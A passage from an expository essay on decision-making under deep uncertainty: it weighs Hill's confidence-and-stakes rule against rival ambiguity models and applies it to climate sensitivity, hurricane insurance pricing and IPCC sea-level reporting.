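The measures can require different levels of confidence. In the original protection problem, the worst consequence is a loss of 100. The largest difference the choice can make is 80, because if ECS exceeds 5°C, the region loses 100 without protection and 20 with it. Both figures call for medium confidence. But suppose the region will also suffer an unrelated loss of a million whatever it decides. Its worst consequence is now a loss of 1,000,100, which calls for high confidence and leads it to pay for protection, although the largest difference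 is still 80. The largest difference seems to capture better what depends on the decision. The worst consequence might suit a region that cannot afford any further loss.

It also matters whether each option has its own stakes. Suppose a more cautious region requires high confidence whenever it could lose more than 60, and that it can also buy partial protection, which costs 5 and cuts the loss from 100 to 50:

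| Option | Worst consequence | Worst expected utility, medium confidence | Worst expected utility, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Partial protection | −55 | −10 | −22 |
| No protection | −100 | −10 | −34 |

If each option has its own stakes, as in Hill's main version, the region evaluates partial protection at medium confidence and no protection at high confidence. Partial protection scores best, at −10. Hill also mentions an alternative in which the stakes are the worst consequence of any available option. The region then evaluates all three options at high confidence and chooses full protection. The second method is easier to defend here because partial protection and no protection depend on the same uncertain quantity, so the region has little reason to trust a probability for one and not for the other.

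### Certain losses and other costs of the rule

Hill's rule might seem to expose a person to bets that together are certain to lose money, because she may offer different odds on the same event depending on the size of the bet. For example, if she knows only that at least 10 of the 100 balls in an urn are black, she might pay no more than $1 million for a ticket that pays $10 million when the next ball drawn is black, but well over 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on the same event.

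*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) shows that nobody can exploit her in this way. She never pays more for a bet than its lowest expected value across the set she is using. The sets are nested, so every prior in the smallest set also belongs to all the others. Under any such prior, each bet she has bought, whatever its size, has an expected value at least equal to its price, and the same is true of all the bets together. The bets therefore cannot lose money overall in every possible state. The argument requires at least one prior in the smallest set, which is another reason to check that a group of findings is consistent before using it.

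Each version of the rule still gives up a requirement of expected utility theory. The unanimity version drops completeness, the requirement that a person can always rank two options. The maxmin version keeps completeness but drops independence, the requirement that a preference between two options should survive when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Critics have devised sequences of choices in which a person who violates either requirement gets into difficulty. Hill cites several replies and argues that expected utility theory's trouble with severe uncertainty outweighs any advantage it has in such sequences. Someone who finds expected utility theory adequate for climate policy has no reason to give up either requirement.

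### What other rules would need from the IPCC

Several older rules also let confidence affect a choice. Bradley and colleagues compare them with Hill's and conclude that the older rules require information the IPCC doesn't provide. We can check this with the protection example, assuming for simplicity that only two priors matter. One gives ECS a 10% chance of exceeding 5°C and belongs to the medium-confidence set. The other gives it a 34% chance and belongs only to the high-confidence set.

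The simplest rule is a weighted average. Each prior *pᵢ* gets a weight *wᵢ* according to the confidence placed in it, the weights add up to 1, and the value of an option is

*V*(*f*) = Σ *wᵢ* × EU*ᵢ*(*f*)

where EU*ᵢ* is the expected utility under prior *pᵢ*. The 34% prior is less plausible than the 10% prior, so it should presumably have a weight below one half. If its weight is 0.30, the expected loss without protection is 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 34 = 17.2, and the region goes without. If its weight is 0.45, the expected loss is 20.8, and the region pays for protection. Both weights respect the order of the two priors, and "medium confidence" gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Averaging also cannot explain why someone would rather bet on the well-sampled urn whichever colour wins.

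Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a variant in 2005 that can. Their smooth model transforms each expected utility before averaging:

*V*(*f*) = Σ *wᵢ* × φ(EU*ᵢ*(*f*))

For a cautious person, the function φ gives bad results extra importance. Suppose φ turns an expected loss of *x* into −*x*². Protection then has a value of −400. If the 34% prior has a weight of 0.30, going without protection has a value of −(0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 1,156) = −416.8, so the region pays for protection, although it would not under simple averaging with the same weight. The region still needs to know the weight, because at 0.25 it would go without protection.

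Hill asks why someone who can give exact weights to the priors would not use them to average the priors into one probability. A person who uses the smooth model may treat a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize differently from a 10% chance of the same prize, which looks like a mistake because the two chances are equal. Marinacci argues that people can reasonably have one attitude to randomness in the world and another to their own ignorance of how the world works. Hill replies that this still leaves no place for confidence. One group of experts may be sure of its weights, while another gives the same weights only because someone insisted on numbers. If both are describing their ignorance of the same process, the model treats their answers alike.

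Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini took a different approach in 2006 with variational preferences. Their rule looks for the worst prior but adds a number *c*(*p*) to the expected utility under each one, so that less plausible priors have less influence:

*V*(*f*) = the lowest value of EU*ₚ*(*f*) + *c*(*p*) for any prior *p*

Let *c* be zero for the 10% prior. The region then pays for protection only if −34 + *c* is below −20 for the other prior, which means *c* must be less than 14. The region cannot calculate *c* from the IPCC's reports.

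Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro proposed another rule in 2009. It divides an option's expected utility under each prior by that prior's confidence score, which is between 0 and 1, and rates the option by the lowest result. It ignores priors whose score is too low. The worst outcome must have a utility of 0, so in the example protection has a utility of 80 and no loss at all has 100. Going without protection has an expected utility of 66 under the 34% prior. If the 10% prior has a score of 1, the region pays for protection when the 34% prior's score is above 0.825, because 66 divided by that score is then less than 80.

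Put side by side, the rules ask the region for different things:

| Rule | When the region pays for protection |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | The 34% prior has a weight above about 0.42 |
| Smooth model, with φ as above | The 34% prior has a weight above about 0.28 |
| Variational preferences | The number added for the 34% prior is below 14 |
| Chateauneuf and Faro | The 34% prior has a confidence score above 0.825 |
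| Hill, with maxmin | The stakes require high confidence |

Other rules here besides Hill's can also respond to the size of the payoffs. With variational preferences and *c* = 20, going without protection has a value of −14 at the original scale, so the region goes without. When the payoffs are a million times larger, adding 20 makes almost no difference to a loss of 34 million, so the region pays for protection. The smooth model can produce the same switch if φ is nearly straight for small losses and bends sharply for large ones.

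Bradley and colleagues remark in a footnote that the newer models have trouble capturing this kind of caution, and refer to Hill's 2013 paper. That paper proves only that the smooth model cannot fit one exact pattern, in which a cautious person prices every version of the urn bet by the known limit once she could lose more than $10 million, but trusts her advisers when less is at stake. The smooth model can still represent a general tendency to be more cautious about larger losses, so the better reason for preferring Hill's rule here is that the smooth model needs weights.

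### Whether confidence has to be a number

Bradley and colleagues say that all the rival rules need a cardinal measure of confidence, because the rules add or multiply the confidence numbers. One can test this by changing the numbers while keeping the priors in the same order. Under variational preferences, if the 10% prior keeps its zero and the 34% prior gets a 10, the region pays for protection. If the 34% prior gets a 100 instead, the region doesn't pay, even though the 34% prior is the less plausible of the two in both cases. The decision can also change in this way under the weighted average, the smooth model and Chateauneuf and Faro's rule.

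*Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1982), also on their list, proposes a rule that passes. The rule discards every prior whose reliability is below a threshold and applies the maxmin rule to the rest. Suppose the 10% prior has a reliability of 0.8, the 34% prior has 0.5, and the threshold is 0.6. Only the 10% prior remains, and the region goes without protection. The decision would be the same if the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, with the threshold still between them. The region could even set the threshold at "medium confidence" and not use numbers for reliability at all.

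The 2017 claim is therefore too strong. In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Hill acknowledges that Gärdenfors and Sahlin use only the order of the priors, as they themselves had noted. For any one decision, their rule and the maxmin version of Hill's can be identical. According to Hill, they lack a formal account of how the threshold depends on the decision, and the cautiousness coefficient provides one. The coefficient also separates caution from beliefs about the climate. If one region uses a single set of 0–10% and another uses 0–34%, an observer who sees only those sets cannot tell whether the regions disagree about the climate or have different attitudes to caution. With Hill's rule, the disagreement would appear in the nested sets and the difference in caution in the coefficient.

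There are good reasons to ask experts only to rank their confidence in different statements. An author may be able to say that she is more confident that one probability is above 50% than that another is below 30%, but she would find it much harder to say that her confidence is 0.7 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Bradley and colleagues add that someone who cannot settle on exact probabilities for the climate will hardly find it easier to choose exact weights for those probabilities.

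The rule still requires numbers. The region in the example had to decide that medium confidence was no longer enough once the possible loss reached 1,000, without knowing how far apart "medium" and "high" are. A ranking of the experts' judgements is enough to build the sets, but whoever writes the cautiousness coefficient has to assign amounts of utility to the confidence levels.

Hill's 2026 paper on combining experts' opinions partly returns to numbers by putting confidence levels on a numerical scale. It gives each prior an "implausibility", the lowest confidence level at which the prior enters the nested sets. The smooth model, variational preferences and Chateauneuf and Faro's rule also use functions of this kind, so the paper can treat these rules and the nested sets within one framework.

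The IPCC could not apply that framework fully just by numbering its five levels from 1 to 5 or by using the urn scale, because both only put the levels in order.

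## Who sets the level of caution, and what can go wrong when it depends on the stakes

In the protection example, the region relied on medium confidence until it could lose more than 1,000. Hill has policymakers choose such a limit and supply the utilities, while scientists supply the nested sets. This works only if scientists can describe their beliefs without also deciding how cautious a policy should be.

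### Separating beliefs from caution

Hill illustrates the problem with Ann and Bob, who each consider a bet that pays $1 billion if the next ball from an urn is black. They know only that every ball is black or white. Both use the maxmin rule, but Ann chooses as if the chance of black could be anything from 0% to 100%, and Bob chooses as if it were between 25% and 75%. If we treat the money as utility, Ann would pay nothing for the bet and Bob would pay up to $250 million.

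A single set of priors for each person doesn't show why Ann and Bob differ. Bob may believe something about the urn that Ann doesn't, perhaps that nobody would fill it with only one colour. Or they may have the same beliefs, and Bob may be more willing to act on weak ones. Under the maxmin rule, a person who is more averse to uncertainty has a larger set, so the set reflects taste as well as belief.

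This matters when one person advises another. If a scientist tells a minister that a probability lies between 25 and 75%, the minister may be adopting the scientist's attitude to risk as well as the scientist's knowledge. The scientist could try to avoid this by reporting every probability that the evidence allows, but that range would usually be too wide to be useful. Even if half of a million draws from an urn are black, the evidence strictly rules out only that none or all of the balls are black. To report a narrower range, the scientist has to decide how much of the remaining doubt to ignore.

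Ann and Bob can both have the same nested sets, with a 25–75% set inside a 0–100% set. For a bet of this size, Ann's cautiousness coefficient selects the outer set and Bob's selects the inner one, so they agree about the urn and differ only in caution. If Ann's nested sets do not include the 25–75% set, she and Bob have different beliefs. Their choices can show which is true, because if they have the same nested sets, there should be some smaller bet for which Ann would also pay 25% of the prize. Hill proves that, when two people share the same utilities and nested sets, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when her coefficient selects a set at least as large as the other's at every level of stakes.

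The smooth model is the only other non-Bayesian model Bradley and colleagues found that separates beliefs from caution in this way, and it needs weights that the IPCC does not provide.

### Value judgements in scientific reports

The model separates beliefs from caution, but authors still have to choose what to publish. AR6 put the chance that ECS exceeds 5°C at 10% at most, with medium confidence. A region that simply uses this figure goes without protection. If AR6 had instead published only a limit of 34%, with high confidence, the same region might have used that and paid for protection.

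Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that authors who report at a single level may seem to be recommending it, even if they chose it only because it let them say something informative. Reporting at two or more levels would leave more of the choice to the reader.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), the philosopher Katie Steele argues that scientific advisers cannot avoid making value judgements, for practical reasons. She builds on Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough before they accept a hypothesis, and that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Critics replied that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Steele agrees that Rudner's argument had faults but defends his conclusion. She considers more of the forms in which scientists might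 report their results, and draws on the difference between private and public decisions.

Reporting confidence on the IPCC's scale can require a value judgement. Suppose a team's confidence in the 10% limit falls between medium and high. If the team rounds up, a region with a lot at stake will rely on the limit and may go without protection it needs. If it rounds down, the region may pay for protection it doesn't need. The team can't determine from the evidence about ECS which mistake would be worse.

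Bradley and colleagues claim only that their model does not itself require scientists to make value judgements. They suggest that a shared confidence scale might largely remove such judgements in practice, and cite Steele on how difficult that would be. A finer scale, such as Hill's urn with its numbers of draws, would reduce the rounding, but scientists would still have to choose what to assess. Assessing the chance of ECS above 5°C, but not the chance of a harvest failing in a particular region, affects which decisions a report can inform. The division of labour can therefore limit scientists' influence on how cautious a policy is, but is unlikely to remove it.

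### Asking policymakers for the levels in advance

Bradley and colleagues propose involving policymakers at the start of an assessment. Policymakers would say which confidence levels they need for the main findings, and authors would work out what they can report at those levels. A city replacing its drains might need less confidence than a country planning its coastal defences, so the requests would differ between chapters. Policymakers and authors would also need a common confidence scale.

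If governments commit to a confidence level before they see the findings, they cannot pick whichever one supports what they already wanted to do. But a government that opposes climate policy could ask for very high confidence from the start, hoping the ranges will be too wide to act on. Requiring authors to also report ranges at a second level would make this less effective.

It is also unclear whose caution the coefficient should express. Bradley and colleagues say that it should reflect the attitudes of people living in different places and at different times, and call this a difficult task. A government cannot ask people who are not yet born what confidence level they would require. It could ask its citizens, but because confidence levels are only ranked, it could take the median answer but not an average.

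### Odds that change with the size of the bet

Whoever sets the coefficient, the rule gives up a condition that expected utility theory shares with the ordinary maxmin rule. Hill calls it stakes independence. Let *q*(*S*) be the largest fraction of a prize *S* that someone would pay for a bet on a given event. Stakes independence requires

*q*(*S*) = *q*(*T*) for any two prizes *S* and *T*

Hill's rule requires only that *q*(*S*) is no greater than *q*(*T*) when *S* is the larger prize.

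The buyer who knew of at least 10 black balls among 100 broke stakes independence, because she would pay at most 10% of the prize when it was $10 million but a larger share when it was $1. In a fuller version of the example, Hill also lets her see two draws, one of them black. With only $1 at stake, she is willing to take the draws into account and might pay 35 cents instead of 10 cents. Hill suggests, as a rule of thumb based on such cases, that the odds a person accepts indicate how probable she thinks an event is, and the amount she will bet at those odds indicates how confident she is in that probability.

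Paying 35 cents for the small ticket is not obviously irrational. It is harder to say what she should do if someone offers her ten million of them.

### A million small decisions

Suppose a million households each face the region's original choice. Each can pay 20 for protection or risk losing 100 if ECS exceeds 5°C. They all have the same nested sets, and they all require high confidence only when they could lose more than 1,000. The table shows what happens if they decide separately, in small groups, or through a government that uses the same sets and the same limit:

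| Who decides | Possible loss | Confidence required | Worst expected loss | Cost of protection | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household | 100 | Medium | 10 | 20 | No protection |
| Ten households together | 1,000 | Medium | 100 | 200 | No protection |
| Eleven households together | 1,100 | High | 374 | 220 | Protection |
| Government, for all million | 100 million | High | 34 million | 20 million | Protection |

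Each household deciding alone declines protection, but the government buys it for all of them, even though the evidence and the cost per household are the same in every row of the table. A group of ten neighbours deciding together also declines, but a group of eleven buys protection for all its members.

Under either expected utility theory or the ordinary maxmin rule, the choice would be the same in every row, because scaling up the payoffs never changes it. Hill's rule does preserve a condition that Hill calls Packaging, which says that someone who would buy each of two bets at a certain price should also buy the two together at the combined price. But the condition holds only if she evaluates all the bets at the same level of stakes, so it does not apply when many small bets add up to a large one.

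The households have not accepted a certain loss, since they gain if ECS stays below 5°C. The problem is that the verdict depends on how someone divides up the decision. An official could present the scheme as a million small grants if they dislike it, or as a single programme if they like it.

The households would all lose at the same time, with no unaffected neighbours to help them, so the total harm would be worse than the sum of the separate losses. A defender of the rule might cite this, and it is a good reason for a government to be more worried than any one household. But the government can include the extra harm in its utilities without requiring more confidence.

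The government could also agree with the households by raising its limit in proportion to the population, from 1,000 to 1,000 million. However, it would then need no more confidence to risk a loss of 100 for each of a million people than one person needs to risk a loss of 100. That gives up much of the appeal of the governor's decision to approve the factory but refuse the maize, because that decision depended on the total harm being larger.

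Another possibility is to make the households more cautious by counting everything that depends on the same unknown quantity as part of each household's stakes. Each household would then require high confidence and buy protection. But many decisions about land, energy and buildings depend on ECS to some extent. If they all required high confidence, we could no longer use the stakes to distinguish important decisions from trivial ones.

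The defender could also accept the result, and argue that households decide separately and may each take a small risk on thin evidence, while the government is responsible for the total. This is reasonable for the households, but it doesn't help a ministry that decides a million cases itself. The ministry should probably set one confidence level for the whole programme and use it in every case. It would still have to decide which cases belong to the programme, and Hill's theory has no rule for that.

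### How the measure of stakes can be manipulated or change

A similar problem arises when the region measures its stakes by the worst consequence. This measure counts every outcome that the decision maker treats as possible, however unlikely. Suppose an adviser points out that, without protection, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a chain of disasters that would cost 5,000. This adds about 0.005 to the expected loss but raises the stakes from 100 to 5,000, so the region now requires high confidence and pays for protection.

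A measure based on the expected size of large losses would be less sensitive to such additions. But to calculate it, the region would need probabilities before it knew which set of priors to use. Hill suggests taking them from either the smallest set or the largest, and these two choices could give quite different answers.

The stakes may also change during a project. Suppose a region could lose 2,000 and can protect itself in two stages. The first stage costs 240 and protects property worth 1,200, and the second costs 160 and protects the remaining 800. With 2,000 at stake, the region requires high confidence. Its worst expected loss without protection is 0.34 × 2,000 = 680, so it plans to build both stages for 400. Building only the first would have a worst expected total cost of 240 + 0.34 × 800 = 512, which is more than building both.

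Ten years later, the first stage is complete and nobody has learned anything new about the climate. The region can now lose only 800, so medium confidence is enough. Its worst expected loss without the second stage is 80, less than the 160 that stage would cost, so the region cancels the rest of its own plan.

The region can avoid this reversal if it keeps measuring losses from where it began. The 240 it has spent and the 800 still at risk add up to 1,040, which calls for high confidence, so it finishes the project. But then money it cannot recover affects its choice, which economists usually advise against.

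### Revising confidence after new evidence

In *Updating confidence in beliefs*, Hill (2022) assumes that new information changes what people believe but not how important they consider a decision to be. He proposes a way to revise the nested sets.

The most obvious method is to revise every prior by Bayes' rule and keep them all. This works badly for someone who starts out knowing nothing. Suppose a new drug could have any cure rate, and 75 of the first 100 patients recover. The probability that the next patient recovers still ranges from essentially 0 to 100%, because the set includes priors that assign probability 1 to some very low or very high cure rate, and no trial result can change those. Another method keeps only the priors that gave the observed result the highest probability. This gives a cure rate of exactly 75%, and would give the same rate if three of the first four patients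 had recovered.

Hill's method keeps the beliefs that a person holds with more confidence and gives up the others first. She chooses a threshold ρ(*L*) for each set *L*. After she observes an event *E*, the revised set is

{*p*(· | *E*) : *p* in *L* and *p*(*E*) ≥ ρ(*L*)}

She discards the priors that gave *E* too low a probability and revises the rest by Bayes' rule. The threshold is lower at higher confidence levels, so she discards fewer priors and draws weaker conclusions. After the drug trial, she might have high confidence that the next patient's chance of a cure is at least 25%, and lower confidence that it is at least 60%. If no priors are left at one level, she uses the beliefs from the next level up.

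We can try this on the region's beliefs about ECS, with invented numbers. Suppose the next decade brings a burst of warming that had a 30% chance of happening if ECS is above 5°C and a 1% chance otherwise. In the medium-confidence set, the prior that comes closest to predicting it is the one that gives ECS above 5°C a probability of 10%. That prior gave the warming a probability of

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.039

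Suppose the threshold is 5% for medium confidence and 2% for high confidence. The region then has to discard its whole medium-confidence set. From the high-confidence set, it keeps the priors that gave ECS above 5°C a probability between about 3.4% and 34%. Updating by Bayes' rule raises these probabilities to between 52% and 94%, and the region now uses that range at both confidence levels. It has lost its more precise belief and has nothing equally precise to replace it with.

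Hill has in mind cases like an investor in August 2007 whose model implied that what the market had just done was almost impossible. A Bayesian who was certain of the model would have to keep it, but Hill's method lets an investor who trusts the model's parameters more than its equations keep the parameters and consider other equations.

He may then abandon plans he made before the crisis, which many Bayesians would count as a fault. Hill replies that the argument for sticking to such plans is strongest when people know beforehand what they might learn, and that surprising events often give them reason to doubt that they knew this.

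The thresholds complicate the division of labour between scientists and policymakers. Hill compares them to significance levels in statistics, and shows that people with higher thresholds draw bolder conclusions from the same data. The 2019 paper calls this attitude "caution in learning" and distinguishes it from caution in decisions. Scientists would have to exercise it whenever they revised their nested sets. If it is partly a matter of values, policymakers do not control all the caution in the final decision, but they could at least ask scientists to state their thresholds.

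### When requiring more confidence favours inaction

Demanding more confidence before acting can leave people exposed to greater danger. For example, suppose a flood would cause a loss of 100, and a barrier that costs 20 would prevent it. The probability of the flood is 25–60% with medium confidence and 10–80% with high confidence. At medium confidence, the barrier is worth building under every prior, because even the lowest probability gives an expected loss of 25, which is more than the barrier costs. A region that uses the unanimity rule therefore builds it.

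The region would build a barrier against the small flood. If every payoff is a million times larger, though, it requires high confidence and so considers a larger set of priors. Some of these give the flood less than a 20% chance, which is too low for the barrier to be worth its cost. Because the barrier is now worth building under some priors but not others, a region that follows Bewley's advice to keep the status quo stays unprotected.

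A larger set contains all the priors of the smaller one, so it can remove unanimous support for a change but never create it. Under this version of the rule, higher stakes can therefore only favour the status quo. That is welcome if the status quo is safe. For example, if the region already had the barrier and were deciding whether to demolish it to save 20 in upkeep, it would keep the barrier because of the same disagreement among the priors.

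Hill recommends the general approach for decisions where people dispute the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The maxmin rule is consistent with that principle in the flood example, since it leads to choosing the barrier at both confidence levels. The unanimity rule conflicts with the principle when the stakes are high and the default is to do nothing.

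A region that prefers the unanimity rule could avoid the problem by applying the maxmin rule whenever the priors lead to different choices, or by making the safest option its default. It should decide this before the scientists report, when it tells them which confidence levels it needs. Otherwise, opponents of a measure can block it by asking for more confidence than the evidence supports.

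## Two applications: hurricane insurance and sea-level planning

Insurers that cover hurricane damage need a probability to set a price, but the models they rely on disagree. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) use Hill's rule to deal with the disagreement. They worked with scientists at a large insurer based in Britain that sells property cover in the United States. Coastal planners face a similar problem with sea level, and AR6 gave them projections at two levels of confidence.

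### Thirteen hurricane models

Insurers usually buy hurricane models from specialist companies, because building their own would cost too much. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of the leading companies, combines 13 models. It starts with two that predict how many hurricanes will reach the US coast. The direct model uses the record of past landfalls, while the indirect model predicts how many storms will form in the Atlantic and what share of them will reach land. RMS also has a version of each that includes sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific Oceans, which makes four of the 13.

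Each of the four has two further variants, which differ in why the 1970s and 1980s had few hurricanes. One assumes a natural cycle, so the quiet period could return. The other assumes that particles in the atmosphere, mainly from volcanoes, cooled the sea and that the cool phase won't return, so it predicts more hurricanes. The thirteenth model assumes that the long-term rate stays constant.

RMS takes a weighted average of the models' results. The company says it scores the models on how well they predict hurricane activity in successive five-year periods of the past 50 years. Roussos and colleagues doubt that anyone can score them reliably. The standard database has about 300 storms that hit the US Atlantic coast, only a third of them major hurricanes. British regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to fail at most once in 200 years, but there are at most 120 years of usable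 data. Experts also disagree about how to score a forecast, and companies use different scoring methods, which can favour different models.

An average also doesn't show how far the models disagree, so an insurer that maximizes expected utility would charge the same price whether the models' results were close together or far apart. Some insurers told Roussos and colleagues that they multiply the average by a safety factor. Managers who aren't involved in the modelling typically choose this factor, and they have no principled way to choose it.

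### From ten invented models to a price

RMS's models are proprietary, so the worked example uses ten invented ones. An insurer wants to sell a single contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in 2021. The smallest set contains only the result of the model with the best score, and each larger set adds the next-best model:

| Models included | Weight of the model added | Chance of a strike | Confidence level |
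|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.7% | 0.70% | Low |
| 1–2 | 20.7% | 0.70–0.71% | Low |
| 1–3 | 15.8% | 0.68–0.71% | Low |
| 1–4 | 11.6% | 0.68–0.74% | Low |
| 1–5 | 11.5% | 0.68–0.76% | Medium |
| 1–6 | 7.3% | 0.61–0.76% | Medium |
| 1–7 | 3.2% | 0.61–0.83% | Medium |
| 1–8 | 3.0% | 0.61–0.86% | Medium |
| 1–9 | 1.7% | 0.61–0.91% | High |
| 1–10 | 1.6% | 0.61–0.92% | High |

The insurer gives the eight-model range medium confidence because the modellers built the eighth model for a different region and don't trust it in Florida. It first considered counting any range with eight or more models as high confidence. Because it always uses the narrowest range at a given level, its high-confidence range would then have ended at the eighth model's result of 0.86%.

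These levels have little in common with the IPCC's. "Medium confidence" here means that the range covers at least five of the ten models, regardless of how strong the evidence for those models is. Roussos and colleagues would prefer insurers to develop a standard for what counts as enough evidence and apply it to all their decisions. Under such a standard, even the widest range might deserve only medium confidence.

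The insurer puts its stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the contract is its whole business but nobody's life depends on it. Its cautiousness coefficient requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9, so it uses the range 0.68–0.76%. Under the maxmin rule, it prices the contract at 0.76%, the highest value in that range, because a strike is the bad outcome for an insurer.

The insurer must hold $100,000 in case it has to pay, and this capital costs it 5% a year. The lowest price at which it can expect to cover its costs is therefore

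price = 0.05 × $100,000 + *p* × $100,000 = $5,000 + *p* × $100,000

where *p* is the probability of a strike. Roussos and colleagues calculate this price at medium confidence, for the weighted average, and for an insurer that doubles the average to be safe. The same formula gives the prices at low and high confidence:

| Basis for the price | Probability used | One contract | Each of 20 contracts |
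|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.70% | $5,700 | $950 |
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 | $970 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 | $1,160 |
| Doubled average | 1.44% | $6,440 | $1,690 |

Going from low to high confidence raises the price of a single contract by less than 4%, because most of the price is the cost of capital. If the insurer sells 20 contracts and spreads that cost over them, the same change raises the price by 22%.

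The calculation in the last column makes more sense for houses too far apart to be hit by the same storm. If all 20 contracts covered houses in Fort Lauderdale, one hurricane would cost the insurer $2 million, and $100,000 of capital would not be nearly enough. Roussos and colleagues also keep the insurer at medium confidence when it sells 20 contracts, although it could now lose more. If the insurer needed high confidence because of the larger stakes, the price of each contract would be $1,160 instead of $1,010. The price therefore depends on how many contracts the insurer considers together, which is a smaller version of the problem with the million households.

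Roussos and colleagues call the doubled price unjustified, and in this example it is hard to defend because 1.44% is well above the highest of the ten results. But they assume the ten models represent all the major scientific views. If the models shared a mistake, the true probability could lie outside their range.

These prices only illustrate the method. Roussos and colleagues did not run the RMS models, measure a real insurer's caution, or check how an insurer using the rule would have fared in past hurricane seasons.

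### Other ways to build the sets

The example assumes that the insurer has a trustworthy ranking of the models, but Roussos and colleagues doubt that real hurricane insurers have one. An insurer that can identify the best model but not rank the others could start with the best model and add the others in order of how close their results are to its results. For the ten invented models, this gives the same sets as the ranking does.

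If no model is clearly better than the others, analysts can take the simple average of all of them and fit a bell curve around it. The middle 50% of the curve could serve as one confidence level and the middle 80% as the next. For the ten invented models, the simple average is 0.77%, and the middle 50% runs from about 0.71% to 0.84%. An insurer that used this as its medium-confidence range would charge about $5,840 for a single contract. That is $80 more than with the original medium-confidence range, which added only $40 to the price based on the weighted average. The choice of method can therefore affect the price more than the decision to use confidence levels.

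The method is hardest to apply when analysts trust neither a ranking nor a bell curve. The climate scientist David Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that this is the case for global climate models, and that their results show only a range of outcomes that nobody should rule out. Roussos and colleagues find this view extreme, but it shows the limits of the method. If it is right, even the widest range of results deserves only low confidence. An insurer that required high confidence would have to use a still wider range, with little basis for deciding how much wider.

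### How much capital to hold

Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, extends the approach to the capital that an insurer keeps to survive a disaster. The insurer first chooses *κ*, the highest probability of ruin it will accept, and *γ*, the confidence level it requires. It then holds

*Z* = the smallest amount *x* such that *P*(losses > *x*) ≤ *κ* for every *P* in the set for *γ*

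An insurer can be more cautious by lowering *κ*, to make ruin less probable, or by raising *γ*, to be surer that the probability is that low.

Bradley illustrates this with three curves from different models, each giving the probability of losses above any given amount. An insurer that accepts a 0.2% chance of ruin and considers all three curves has to hold about $10 million. A reinsurer, which sells insurance to insurers, might rely on only one curve and need $8 million. Both companies can then gain if the reinsurer takes on the rarest losses, because it needs less capital to cover them.

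Similarly, if the best estimates for a hurricane and an earthquake are equal but scientists know more about hurricanes, the insurer should charge more for earthquake cover. It may still want to sell some, because an earthquake is unlikely to happen at the same time as a hurricane.

Bradley simplifies these calculations by keeping *γ* the same whatever is at stake. They therefore show how an insurer could use a confidence level, but not how it should adjust that level to the stakes. Bradley cites growing evidence that insurers charge extra when the probabilities of a catastrophe are uncertain. There is little evidence that they model this uncertainty explicitly or have procedures other than averaging for managing it.

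### Reporting sea level at two confidence levels

Bradley and colleagues recommended in 2017 that IPCC authors report the same quantity at more than one confidence level. They accepted that authors could not cover every level for every finding, and suggested adding a second level where the evidence allows it and it would inform readers.

Using two confidence levels could also replace AR5's practice of writing "likely" instead of "very likely" to allow for what the studies had missed. AR5 did this for the sea-level range that covers the middle 90% of model results. Roussos and colleagues would rather call such a range "very likely" with medium confidence and "likely" with high confidence, which keeps doubt about the models separate from the probability.

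AR5's adjustment did confuse readers. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, looked at five regional assessments that used AR5's sea-level numbers without help from an IPCC author. AR5's likely range was meant to have about a 66% chance of containing future sea level, but four of the assessments gave that chance as 90% and the fifth as 66–100%. AR5 also warned that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. Four of the five assessments tried to allow for this, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as its reason.

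AR6's sea-level authors, several of whom wrote the 2023 paper, therefore included the doubtful part in the main tables and figures. Most of the doubt concerns Antarctica, where floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them. If the shelves break up, they could expose ice cliffs tall enough to collapse under their own weight. Scientists disagree about whether this process, called marine ice cliff instability, would happen and how fast.

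AR6 gives several probability distributions for sea-level rise, each based on a different way of projecting changes in the ice sheets. Two use results from large groups of ice-sheet models. A third uses a single Antarctic model that includes the collapse of ice cliffs, and a fourth uses a structured survey of experts. AR6 combines the first two in a p-box rated medium confidence, then adds the other two to form a wider p-box rated low confidence.

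To get a range from a p-box, the authors took the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile of any distribution in it. Every distribution in the box then gives the range a probability of at least 66%. For very high emissions, AR6 projects the following rise in average sea level by 2100, compared with 1995–2014:

| AR6's label | Ice-sheet projections included | Median | 17th–83rd percentile range |
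|---|---|---|---|
| Medium confidence | Two groups of ice-sheet models | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| Low confidence | The same, plus the ice-cliff model and the expert survey | 0.88 m | 0.63–1.60 m |

The lower ends are equal because the added projections only extend the range upwards. For low emissions, the medium-confidence range is 0.32–0.62 m, and the poorly understood processes add relatively little. AR6 gives no low-confidence range for intermediate emissions, which current policies are leading to, because too little research was available.

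The disagreement grows with time. For 2300, under very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gives a rise of 9.5–16.2 m, while the other methods give 1.7–6.3 m.

The summary for policymakers shows the top of the low-confidence range as a dashed curve labeled "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". The IPCC uses "low-likelihood" here to include outcomes whose probability is not well known, and Kopp and colleagues explain that this meaning applies to the curve. The curve follows an 83rd percentile, so in at least one of the distributions, sea level has a 17% chance of rising even higher if emissions are very high. A reader could easily take the label to mean that such a rise is improbable.

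### Confidence labels in the wrong order

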